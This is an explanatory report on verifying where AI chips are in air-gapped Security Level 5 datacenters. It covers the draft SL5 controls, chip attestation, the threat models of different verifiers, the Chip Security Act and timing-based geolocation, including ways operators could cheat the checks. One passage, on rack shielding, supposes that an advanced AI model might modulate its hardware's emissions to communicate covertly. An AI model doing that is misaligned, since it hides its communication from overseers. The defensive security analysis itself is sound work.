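# Verifying where AI chips are in air-gapped Security Level 5 datacenters

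## What SL5 isolation requires of a datacenter

Location verification means checking that an AI chip is where someone claims it is. The prover, usually the company that runs the datacenter, makes the claim, and the verifier, which might be a regulator, checks it. The chips are accelerators, specialised processors such as datacenter graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run large AI models. The leading remote method is to time a chip's reply to a message from a computer at a known place, because a quick reply cannot have travelled far. This works only if messages can pass between the chip and the outside world.

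Security Level 5 (SL5) is a proposed standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable state attackers. An SL5 datacenter is air-gapped, meaning no network connection runs from its protected network to any outside one, so an outside verifier can't check a chip's location over a network. Other SL5 rules determine who may approach a chip and which instruments they may carry, and therefore much of what a verifier can do instead.

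### The five levels and the SL5 attacker

The term SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by a US non-profit research institution on how to protect a model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. Producing them takes a great deal of computing power and data, but a thief with a copy needs little more than the computing power to run it. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, the report sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill and matches each class with a security level.

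SL1 should defend against amateurs, SL2 against professionals looking for an easy target, SL3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 against the ordinary operations of the leading state cyber agencies. SL5 should defend against those same agencies when the theft is among their top priorities. RAND describes these attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum, so a real attacker may fall between two of them.

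The lower levels are much closer to being put into practice than SL5. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security requirements, called controls, that an organisation could put in place step by step within six to 12 months. SL5 has only a partial first draft, written by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from AI companies, datacenter operators and government specialists.

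The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes a state-backed attacker whose operations are comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. It may recruit insiders, tamper with hardware on its way to the site, break in physically or pick up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off.

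Besides weights, the draft also protects research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, and the model's inputs and outputs. A July 2026 RAND report likewise extends the 2024 framework to algorithmic insights and defines five separate security levels for them.

An air gap would poorly suit a company that makes its money by selling access to a chatbot. RAND's 2024 report assumed that developers would usually need their models online, and treated this need as a limit on how far the models could be isolated. Thiergart and colleagues instead consider an AI company close to automating its own research. They argue that by then a model's value would come mostly from work inside the company, and much less from public service. If so, the most valuable chips are also the most likely to be air-gapped.

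The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of the draft, dated March 2026 and apparently still current, therefore covers things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chip features. The draft is an overlay on Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's controls and adds guidance or specific values. Codes such as SC-7 are the catalogue's numbering. Thiergart and colleagues do not discuss location verification, so the consequences for a verifier described here are all inferences from the draft's rules.

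### One air gap around several sites

The SL5 Network is the network on which a company develops, trains and uses its protected models. Control SC-7 prohibits connections from it to any external network. The air gap surrounds the whole SL5 Network, which may include several datacenters and remote offices (the draft gives San Francisco as an example) joined by encrypted links. Each of these sites must meet all the SL5 requirements.

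An SL5 Network can span several buildings, so proof that a chip is on the network does not show which building it is in. The prover could move the chip from one site to another without taking it off the network. Messages can still travel between sites inside the air gap, so an internal timing check is possible, but it would run on equipment that the prover controls.

Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in series at each end of the link, and the two must come from different suppliers. This follows a "Rule of Two" from the US National Security Agency (NSA). If one device has a flaw in its firmware or key handling, the other still protects the data. Both devices must be validated at Level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware.

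Even so, Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against attackers of this class. If no one can, companies would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media, and they might have to give up training a model across several locations.

The SL5 Network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the systems with direct access to protected weights. Training and inference (running a finished model) happen there. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave, and nobody may program interactively inside one. When AI models write and run research experiments, they run them in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 Network.

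Each Weight Enclave must sit in one physical facility, and enclaves at different facilities must not have a direct network connection. The draft calls enclaves air-gapped subnetworks, although they keep a controlled interface to the rest of the SL5 Network through which code enters and results leave. The one-facility rule helps with verifying location. If a verifier can establish that a chip belongs to a particular enclave, and that the operator has followed the rule, the verifier can infer which building the chip is in. No equivalent rule covers chips in the wider SL5 Network.

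Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so that theft is slow even if every other defence fails. The time needed to copy a model out is its size divided by the permitted rate. According to RAND's 2024 report, frontier models, the most advanced of their time, were in the range of terabytes. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at an illustrative cap of one megabit per second the transfer would take 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a threshold. They also note that the defence depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that legitimately cross the boundary, and would need replacing if that changed.

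The cap should not hinder a verifier much. A chip's signed statement of its identity might be ten kilobytes, which would cross the boundary in less than a tenth of a second at the same illustrative rate. But the ban on external connections applies to any amount of data, so the statement cannot reach an outside verifier over a network.

### What may enter a Red Zone

All SL5 Network hardware, and every place from which staff use the network, must be inside a Red Zone. A Red Zone is a physically hardened area where the company may process or store SL5-protected information. A Black Zone has no network path to that information. The same building may contain both, so a chip could be in the right building but outside the Red Zone.

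The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier. The draft bans windows except where safety codes require them, and those windows must be shielded and unable to open. Sensors cover the entry points and detect movement inside. Staff enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following an authorised person in.

Control SC-15(3) bars wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment from Red Zones. All connections must be wired, and the operator must remove or disable any wireless capability. The rule has no exception for verifiers, so an inspector could not film the racks, carry a phone between them or use radio tags that report a chip's position. The control does not ban wired instruments that have no camera, microphone or radio, but the operator would still have to let them in and would have good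 reason to hesitate. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists access to air-gapped networks among the routes open to an attacker, and a device from outside could provide that access.

Radio would be of little use in any case, because Red Zones need shielding against electromagnetic leakage. An attacker nearby can sometimes reconstruct information from a computer's emissions. In Weight Enclaves, the racks that process protected models need a further shield with 100 decibels of attenuation between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which leaves one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Thiergart and colleagues add that these racks need shielding because an advanced AI model might modulate its hardware's emissions to communicate covertly, a risk that older rules for secure rooms did not have to consider.

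The shielding also blocks incoming signals, including those from navigation satellites, which fall within that frequency range. A chip in such a rack could not use satellite navigation to find its position, even if it had a receiver and wireless devices were allowed. Whether racks need the full 100 decibels is still undecided, but the Red Zone would keep its outer shield either way.

Under control PE-2(3), only staff with the highest clearance, SenL-5, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. SenL stands for "sensitivity level" and grades people by how much access they have to protected models and critical systems. SenL-5 and SL5 are levels on separate scales. Everyone below SenL-5, including vendors and people with the next clearance down, needs a continuous escort by a SenL-5 holder, who works for the operator or has passed its vetting. The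 operator logs everything the escorted person does. The draft has no special category for outside inspectors. Unless the operator agrees to clear them, they would count as escorted visitors, and the party under inspection would supply the escort.

Control SR-10 calls for physical inspection of critical hardware components before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-ray imaging, material analysis and electrical testing. Another control has the operator test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that their security features work. These checks are meant to detect tampering and counterfeits, and the draft assigns them to the operator. A verifier who took part could conveniently record which chips arrived, since the chips are already unpacked and being examined before they enter service. That record would not show whether the chips stayed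 in the datacenter.

### What the chips must be able to prove

SL5 also requires accelerators to support attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement of its identity and firmware state. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip's hardware, where the host computer cannot read it. When the chip starts up, it records measurements, in effect a fingerprint, of the firmware it loads. It can then sign those measurements with its key, and anyone who holds a matching certificate can check the signature.

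With a signature alone, a prover could record a genuine answer once and replay it for years after moving the chip. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip must include in what it signs. If *n* is the nonce, *m* the firmware measurements and *k* the chip's secret key, the chip replies with *m* and the signature Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *m*), where ‖ joins the two values. A recorded reply fails the check because its signature covers an old nonce. Thiergart and colleagues do not use the standard cryptographic terms "nonce", "prover" and "verifier", but their description of attestation fits this pattern.

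The draft uses remote attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine and runs authorised firmware before a system sends it sensitive data, not to establish where the chip is. The remote party can be another machine inside the same air gap, so no outside connection is necessary. The signed statement doesn't include the chip's location, and the chip would produce equally valid signatures in the declared datacenter or on another continent. A verifier can therefore use attestation to identify the chip that is answering, but needs another method to tie that chip to a building.

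The control on attestation, IA-3, applies to accelerators within Weight Enclaves. It is less clear whether accelerators elsewhere need attestation, because the draft's purchasing rules list it among the features that contracts for accelerators should specify, without limiting it to enclaves. A verifier who wants to account for every chip on a site would need to know whether the operator had interpreted the draft as calling for attestation outside the enclaves.

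The other limit is the hardware now on sale. Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial accelerators fall short of SL5 and that their makers' threat models exclude physical attacks, which is why SL5 requires protection against tampering. They leave open whether suitable chips will arrive in time. The shortfall is serious for location verification because a dishonest prover has physical possession of the chip and ample time to attack it.

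### SL5 is not a government classification

Much of this is deliberately modeled on the rules for handling state secrets. For buildings, the draft adopts some of the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs the secure rooms where US agencies and contractors handle intelligence material. Which rules apply depends on what the company wants to guard against. The minimum set covers theft of weights and keys, and guarding against sabotage or the theft of research ideas would add more rules.

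For computer systems, the SL5 draft is intended to build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle information classified as secret. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned web page, says that Impact Level 6 adds several federal standards to the same NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft uses, and that SL5 starts from Impact Level 6 but selects different controls and adds new ones. A detailed mapping between the two is planned for later versions of the draft.

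Meeting these requirements does not make an SL5 datacenter a classified one. The draft replaces "classified information" with "SL5-protected information", a category that the company defines, and replaces government clearances with the company's own SenL-5 vetting. A bigger departure is that the company's chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a facility complies. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open problem whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

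Self-certification may be tolerable for a company protecting its own secrets, since a false certificate would mainly deceive the company itself. But if a location verifier is worried that the operator might misreport where its chips are, a certificate signed by the operator's own security officer adds very little. Escorts and access logs don't help either if they all come from the same company. An SL5 facility could therefore keep out a foreign intelligence service and still give an outside verifier no independent evidence about any of its chips.

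### Official standards and existing sites

Government standards for AI datacenters are at an earlier stage than the SL5 draft might suggest, though few dispute the need for them. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 review of existing standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the facilities that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure, exposed to capable states and sophisticated insiders because so much value is concentrated in them. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI datacenters.

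The main official product so far is *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which NIST released in July 2026 as the initial public draft of Special Publication 800-239. It compares AI datacenters with the older supercomputing centres for which NIST already has security guidance. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative. A location check behind an air gap depends most on those areas.

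The datacenter modeled in the text is also connected, with an access zone for users and data and a storage system that often draws on outside sources. The text is an analysis with basic recommendations, intended as groundwork for later guidelines. Its comment period closed on 25 September 2026.

Tomlinson works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that produced the draft jointly with NIST's computing laboratory. Guo and Tomlinson say that a security framework for the whole datacenter is still being developed. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists a talk by Tomlinson, "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework". Thiergart presented SL5 and a RAND researcher presented SL3 in the same session. Officials are evidently listening to private proposals, though nothing in the agenda suggests that they will adopt any part of SL5.

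AI software already runs on classified government networks. Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, a vendor's sales page, claims more than six years of deployment on classified networks, and authorisation for Impact Level 6 and for JWICS, the top-secret network of the US intelligence agencies. It names no facility and does not give the number, size or location of air-gapped AI datacenters.

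Plans for new sites are only partly public. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* assesses 12 sites that the Department of War has offered for datacenter leases and compares them with 17 Department of Energy sites. It ranks them mainly by the cost and availability of power. Federal land is a plausible location for a high-security datacenter, but a site's inclusion in the report does not mean the government intends to build an air-gapped or classified facility there.

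RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) offers a more specific design for SL5. It proposes purpose-built facilities that would run finished models for users such as emergency services and national security agencies. The task force's draft forbids all external connections, but RAND's design relies on data diodes, links that physically allow data to pass in only one direction. Because the two proposals define isolation differently, a verifier would need to know which one an operator had followed. The report argues that such a facility could be built today with proven technologies, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as trade-offs. It recommends that interested parties begin detailed design and prototyping.

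That recommendation suggests that nobody has built an SL5 datacenter yet. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page by the task force's parent organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, also says that current best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach SL5, and that on the present path the companies will probably automate AI research before they get there. No public source identifies a datacenter that the company itself or anyone else has certified as meeting SL5, though a classified facility that would qualify may exist. Until an SL5 datacenter is publicly known, outsiders cannot test a location verification method in a working one. They also have to judge any method against the rules in a first draft, which is expected to change significantly.

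## Deciding who needs proof of location and what it must show

The amount and kind of evidence a verifier needs depend on who the verifier is. An owner who suspects its own technicians can send someone to open the rack, but a foreign government may never be allowed into the datacenter and may suspect the owner as well. The first step is therefore to establish who the verifier is, whom it distrusts and what it wants to know.

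Most current interest in verifying where AI chips are comes from chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers buy them legally elsewhere and send them on. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes the usual route in Transformer's September 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

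Nobody knows the total scale of chip diversion. *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, a letter that the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026) published in March, quotes the head of US export controls as fearing that the cases his officials catch are "just the tip of the iceberg". Nvidia, whose chips are involved in most known cases, has called the diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to the news site Infobae. Diversion typically happens in transit, according to Transformer's article. A check that begins once a datacenter has installed its chips may therefore come too late.

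### Five claims about the same chips

A statement that chips are where they should be can mean any of five things. Suppose a company exports 1,000 accelerators to an air-gapped site in an allied country. The site has two buildings, A and B, on one protected network, and the operator declares that all 1,000 chips are in building A.

The weakest claim is that the chips are in the permitted country. Import records and delivery receipts support it, if they are genuine. But the claim would still be true if the chips were in another building, or in a warehouse at the other end of the country.

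To show that the chips are in building A, the operator could let an inspector in to count them. A count would not show that these are the chips the exporter sold, because the racks might hold replicas or older chips with new labels. The inspector could check this by sending each chip a nonce and verifying the signed reply against the manufacturer's certificates. The inspector would also have to be sure that the reply came from the chip in the rack, not from one in building B over the internal network.

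Suppose the inspector returns a year later and finds the same 1,000 chips. The two inspections wouldn't prove an operator's claim that none had left in between, because some could have spent ten months elsewhere and come back before the second visit. Building A might also contain 500 undeclared accelerators in a room the inspector never entered.

Set notation makes these last two claims easier to separate. Let *D* be the set of declared chips and *P*(*t*) the set of chips in the building at time *t*. Successful inspections at times *t*₀ and *t*₁ show that every declared chip was there on both occasions, so *D* ⊆ *P*(*t*₀) and *D* ⊆ *P*(*t*₁). The claim that no chip has left requires *D* ⊆ *P*(*t*) at every moment in between as well. The claim that no undeclared chips are present requires the reverse inclusion, *P*(*t*) ⊆ *D*. Checking every chip on the operator's list, however often, gives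 no evidence for that, because undeclared chips are not on the list.

An air gap makes all of this harder because the chips can't respond to outside queries. In a connected datacenter, a verifier could query every chip each day and investigate any that stopped responding. In an air-gapped one, a verifier outside the site can't tell a missing chip from an installed one. A smuggler could also falsely claim that a site was air-gapped to explain why its chips didn't respond. None of the cases in Cotton and Huizenga's letter involved this tactic, but a verifier should probably confirm that a site is isolated before accepting that explanation.

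### The facility's owner

Nobody appears to have published threat models for location verifiers at SL5 sites, so much of what follows is inferred from the SL5 draft and from research on export controls.

The owner has the easiest task. It can see the purchase records, rack maps and access logs, and its own cleared staff can enter the Red Zone. It already knows which country and building its chips should be in, but it needs to know that no chip has left and that nobody has swapped one.

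An insider might steal an accelerator to sell it, or to give it to a state laboratory that would try to extract the secret key from the hardware. If the laboratory succeeded, it could build a device that impersonates the missing chip. An attacker might also replace a genuine chip with an altered one during delivery or repair. A swap leaves the number of chips unchanged, so the owner has to check each chip's identity as well as count them. The owner also needs to look for undeclared hardware, since an extra device in a rack could be there to steal data.

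The people best placed to steal a chip may also keep the inventory, so the owner should not let the same staff both handle the chips and reconcile the records. The draft's two-person rule helps unless both people work for the attacker.

### The chip maker

The manufacturer knows which chips it made and can recognise each one by its key. After the sale, it can see and enter only what its contract with the customer allows. In an SL5 facility, its engineers would need an escort.

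Nvidia's legal duty to follow chips after sale is limited. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia is not responsible for chips that a distributor resells unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert them. Warning signs create a duty to inquire, and an exporter can't escape that duty by avoiding the information. Because a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world, Nvidia may not know who the final customer is.

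One smuggling ring described in Cotton and Huizenga's letter used straw purchasers to hide who was really buying Nvidia chips, and removed the manufacturer's labels. A manufacturer should therefore expect false buyers and relabelled equipment. It should mainly check that the chips reached the customer's site and that they are the ones it sold. It can't say much about undeclared chips, particularly if another company made them.

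Nvidia has recently taken on more of this work. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will check customers' sites after delivery and some overseas cloud providers must use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. An air-gapped operator could allow the visits, but the air gap would stop the tool from sending data to Nvidia.

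A government relying on these checks should remember that the manufacturer profits from the sales it checks. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Transformer's article disputes this, citing several reported cases.

### The government that licensed the export

In the United States this verifier is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. It has licence applications and export filings, which give quantities and end users. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today, and that the general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. The exception is for datacenter operators that BIS has approved in advance, who must keep such logs and report twice a year. Without a current list, an inspector could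 count the chips in a building but would have nothing to compare the count with.

BIS can inspect sites abroad, but it may need the host government's cooperation to access a foreign company's records and premises. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but invasive and too costly to be routine. They suggest that independent auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. An SL5 operator might prefer vetting a few regular auditors to admitting a different official each time.

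This verifier must expect smugglers to divert chips on the way to the site, re-export them after an inspection, or stage the inspection itself. In the 2026 Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers built dummy servers to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. Such smugglers have money and patience but probably can't extract a key from a modern chip, so a reply signed with that key would be stronger evidence than a label.

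When the operator is an allied government, it has less reason to smuggle chips to China, though its contractors might. It also has better grounds to refuse inspectors entry, particularly to a military site, and may treat the building's contents as secret. The licensing government can threaten to withhold future shipments, but it can't easily force an inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check that can be evaded is still valuable if it makes evasion more expensive. That standard is reasonable against smugglers, who are trying to make a profit, but much less reassuring against a state.

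### A rival state under an AI agreement

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that methods developed for export controls could later help monitor international agreements on AI. If two rival states agreed to limit their AI development and each wanted to confirm where the other's chips were, the inspectors at an SL5 site would work for a rival state, the kind of attacker the site exists to keep out.

The host state would want to show the other state's inspectors as little as possible, perhaps a list of chip identities and a count, but not the rack layout, the firmware or the protected network. An SL5 operator would probably refuse to admit the inspectors, even under escort, so an agreement would have to create a special right of entry, or rely on a third party or on equipment that both states trusted.

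Inspectors must assume that the operator has the full support of the host state, which could forge customs records or prepare a convincing decoy site. The state might also order a domestic chip maker to copy secret keys or issue false certificates so that one device could impersonate another. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to accept certificates from the other's manufacturers as sufficient proof.

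A rival state might need evidence for all five claims, but undeclared chips would worry it most. Even a perfect inventory of one building would not reveal extra chips that a cheating state could keep in an undeclared facility. If the agreement also limited what the declared chips may compute, the verifier would have to check that separately.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks by law, though only for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447 in the House and S. 1705 in the Senate) in May 2025. The original bill would have required location verification within 180 days (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

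The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered the measure as an amendment, apparently to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman gave the last approval needed to include it. Her unnamed sources said the text had changed little. As of 4 December, Congress had neither released nor passed the final defence package, so the Act is not yet law and its wording may still differ from the June version.

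That version, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, covers products under export classifications 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, and close equivalents, if they are designed or marketed for datacenters. In practice these are advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The requirement applies when someone exports a product, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The text excludes chips in the United States, so an SL5 datacenter there would be exempt, but an overseas site on the same SL5 Network would not.

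The Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for these products. Four kinds would qualify:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the department considers reliable;
- timed messages, or pings, between the chip and a trusted landmark server;
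- any other method, or combination of methods, that the department finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

Here, "attestation" means a company's statement, not a chip's cryptographic signature. The June text requires the US company to certify, in a way that can be verified, that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The text does not mention an oath, although Infobae describes the attestation as a sworn statement.

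Inspections or company statements could therefore satisfy the Act without any network connection, if the department accepted them. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and parties, but the Act does not mention government, classified or unconnected facilities. The Act includes a waiver, but the department could use it only after finding, among other things, that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness. The waiver would therefore be poorly suited to exempting an allied defence ministry's datacenter.

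An isolated site abroad would therefore depend on the department's discretion. Officials might make pings the normal method to save money, since Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre, found them the cheapest option.

The Act's requirements for what a mechanism must prove are also modest. It must show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that the department names, so the proof concerns which country a chip is in. An audit might also establish which building a chip is in, but the Act does not require a search for undeclared chips.

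The text also does not say how often "periodic" is. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because operators could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound, and it matters more at an air-gapped site, where no pings would check the chips' location between visits.

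### Industry's objection and the sponsors' reply

In a statement on 3 March, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) refused to support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It warned that such features could undermine trust in American chips abroad. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, had earlier joined SIA and others in a letter urging lawmakers to evaluate such approaches with technical experts before requiring them. This is probably the letter that Transformer's article dates to July 2025.

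Both objections are somewhat weaker now, because the later text allows audits and company attestations as alternatives to pings and has the Commerce Department assess the options before requiring any.

Cotton and Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsors, did not answer SIA by name. In their 20 March letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, they concede that "no tool is foolproof" but argue that location checks would let American companies sell with more confidence and open new markets. They also ask Lutnick to start requiring technical measures before the bill passes. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga says the bill benefited from industry feedback.

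Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has more directly challenged the claim that the measures are infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said they could implement them. Foster said the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Neither his account nor the sponsors' letter addresses chips that have no outside connection.

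Another objection concerns secrecy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that, because manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad, a flaw in the mechanism could expose the location of chips in sensitive government and military systems. An air gap would block most remote attempts to collect that information. But a verifier's list of chips and buildings would also interest an attacker, and would probably be stored on a computer outside the SL5 facility.

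### How precise and how soon

A verifier should ask for no more precision than it needs to check the claim, because the operator has to reveal every extra detail. How long the verifier can wait for proof depends on how quickly cheating would do harm. A thief can take a stolen chip out of the country within a day. A government fighting smuggling can tolerate a longer delay if it finds out in time to stop the next shipment. A rival state would want to detect missing chips before the other side could use them for a large training run.

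The values in this table are rough judgments based on those differences, and no law or standard sets them. The six-month figure comes from the reporting interval for datacenter operators pre-approved by BIS.

| Verifier | Main claim to prove | Precision needed | Acceptable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility's owner | No chip has left, and each is the chip the owner installed | Individual rack position | Hours for a missing chip; before first use for a replacement |
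| Chip maker | The chips it sold reached the declared customer | Customer's site | Before the next large shipment to that customer |
| Government that licensed the export | The chips remain in the permitted country, and in the named building if the licence specifies one | Country at least; building where specified | Up to about six months |
| Rival state under an AI agreement | No declared chip has left, and no undeclared chips are present | Building, with a complete inventory of its chips | Days to a few weeks |

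## How timing locates a chip, and what the air gap removes

Delay-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to reply to a computer at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the two. An air gap prevents a computer outside the protected network from taking this measurement. A computer inside the network could still take it, but the operator would then control almost everything the measurement depends on.

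### One timed challenge

The computer at the known place, called a landmark server, records the time and sends the chip a nonce to sign. When the signed reply arrives, the landmark records the time again, checks the signature and works out how far away the chip could be.

Let RTT be the round-trip time, *t* the least processing time that the verifier can be sure of, and *v* the speed of the signal. The signal had at most RTT − *t* in which to travel, and it had to cover the distance twice. The distance *d* between the landmark and the chip therefore satisfies

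*d* ≤ *v*(RTT − *t*)/2.

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a reply takes 1 millisecond and the verifier allows no time for processing, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.001 / 2 = 100 km away. Radio and laser links can be faster, so a verifier who can't rule them out should use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, which gives a limit of 150 km.

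Overestimating *t* makes the circle too small. Suppose the verifier assumes that signing takes 0.5 milliseconds, but the operator has found a way to do it in 0.1. The operator could use the spare 0.4 milliseconds to keep the chip 40 km farther away, by fibre, than the formula allows. Setting *t* to zero is always safe, but it makes the circle larger and less useful.

A slow computation makes this problem much worse. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a chip by small manufacturing differences, so that the check doesn't depend on a secret key. In their test with 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, a single reading identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two readings always did. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who finished 1% sooner would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel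 acknowledge that a cheating operator might speed up the computation, for example by overclocking, and call for more adversarial testing before anyone relies on the method.

Timing from one landmark puts the chip within a circle, and timing from several puts it in the area where their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this to a rented GPU, checking its reply times against the true location and 11 false datacenter locations around the world. The timings were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. An operator could have claimed either of the other two without contradicting the measurements.

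### Real networks are slower than the formula

Brass and Aarne set out the method for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They note that internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In their example, data travels 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 km apart, and passes through Stockholm twice.

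Some routes are too slow for timing to locate a chip. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. Light in fibre can reach the farthest point on Earth, about 20,000 km away, and return in about 200 milliseconds, so a reply that takes longer could have come from anywhere.

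Brass and Aarne apply real network measurements to two hypothetical chips, using a landmark in Osaka. The first chip is in Tokyo, as declared, and its signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way. A signal in fibre covers at most 933 km in that time, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. The second chip is supposed to be in Japan, but someone has diverted it to Shanghai. Its signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the limit is 4,848 km. That range includes both Japan and much of China, so a regulator would have to investigate further.

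The Tokyo result depends on the assumed speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the first circle grows to about 1,400 km, just wide enough to include Shanghai. An honest operator in Tokyo would then fail the test unless the verifier added a closer landmark. Based on some experiments with real delays, IAPS suggests that using the vacuum speed might wrongly fail honest operators' chips more than half the time.

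Calibrating the landmarks can also reduce false alarms. In an unsigned implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the landmarks time messages to each other across known distances, and the results are used to estimate the greatest distance that usually goes with each delay. Each landmark then sends the chip a series of messages, typically 20, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can only add delay. The outline cites research that achieved a median error of less than 100 km, including a European test with 80 landmarks.

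That is precise enough for most questions about which country a chip is in. But calibration replaces a physical limit with an assumption about ordinary traffic. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a location protocol by Sheng and colleagues, also starts from the problem that internet delays are not directly proportional to distance. An operator with a private link that is straighter and less congested than the public internet could send data faster than the calibrated limit allows, though still slower than light.

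### Why a slow reply proves nothing

An operator can easily delay a reply, but this only increases the RTT and makes the chip look farther away. If a reply from a chip in Shanghai is delayed, the circle around Osaka gets bigger and still contains Shanghai. The operator can't use delay to produce a small circle that contains Tokyo and excludes China.

IAPS therefore suggests a fixed time limit for the reply. If it arrives later, the verifier can't rule out a restricted location. A congested network can also delay replies, so a late one doesn't prove cheating. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends repeating the measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that a very long delay might expand the chip's possible area to the whole globe, which could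 itself alert a regulator to tampering.

This protection depends on treating every measurement as an upper limit on distance. Some geolocation software instead calculates the most likely point, and an operator can shift that point by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delay moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A verifier who wants to prove that a chip is in a permitted area should therefore rely only on the circles.

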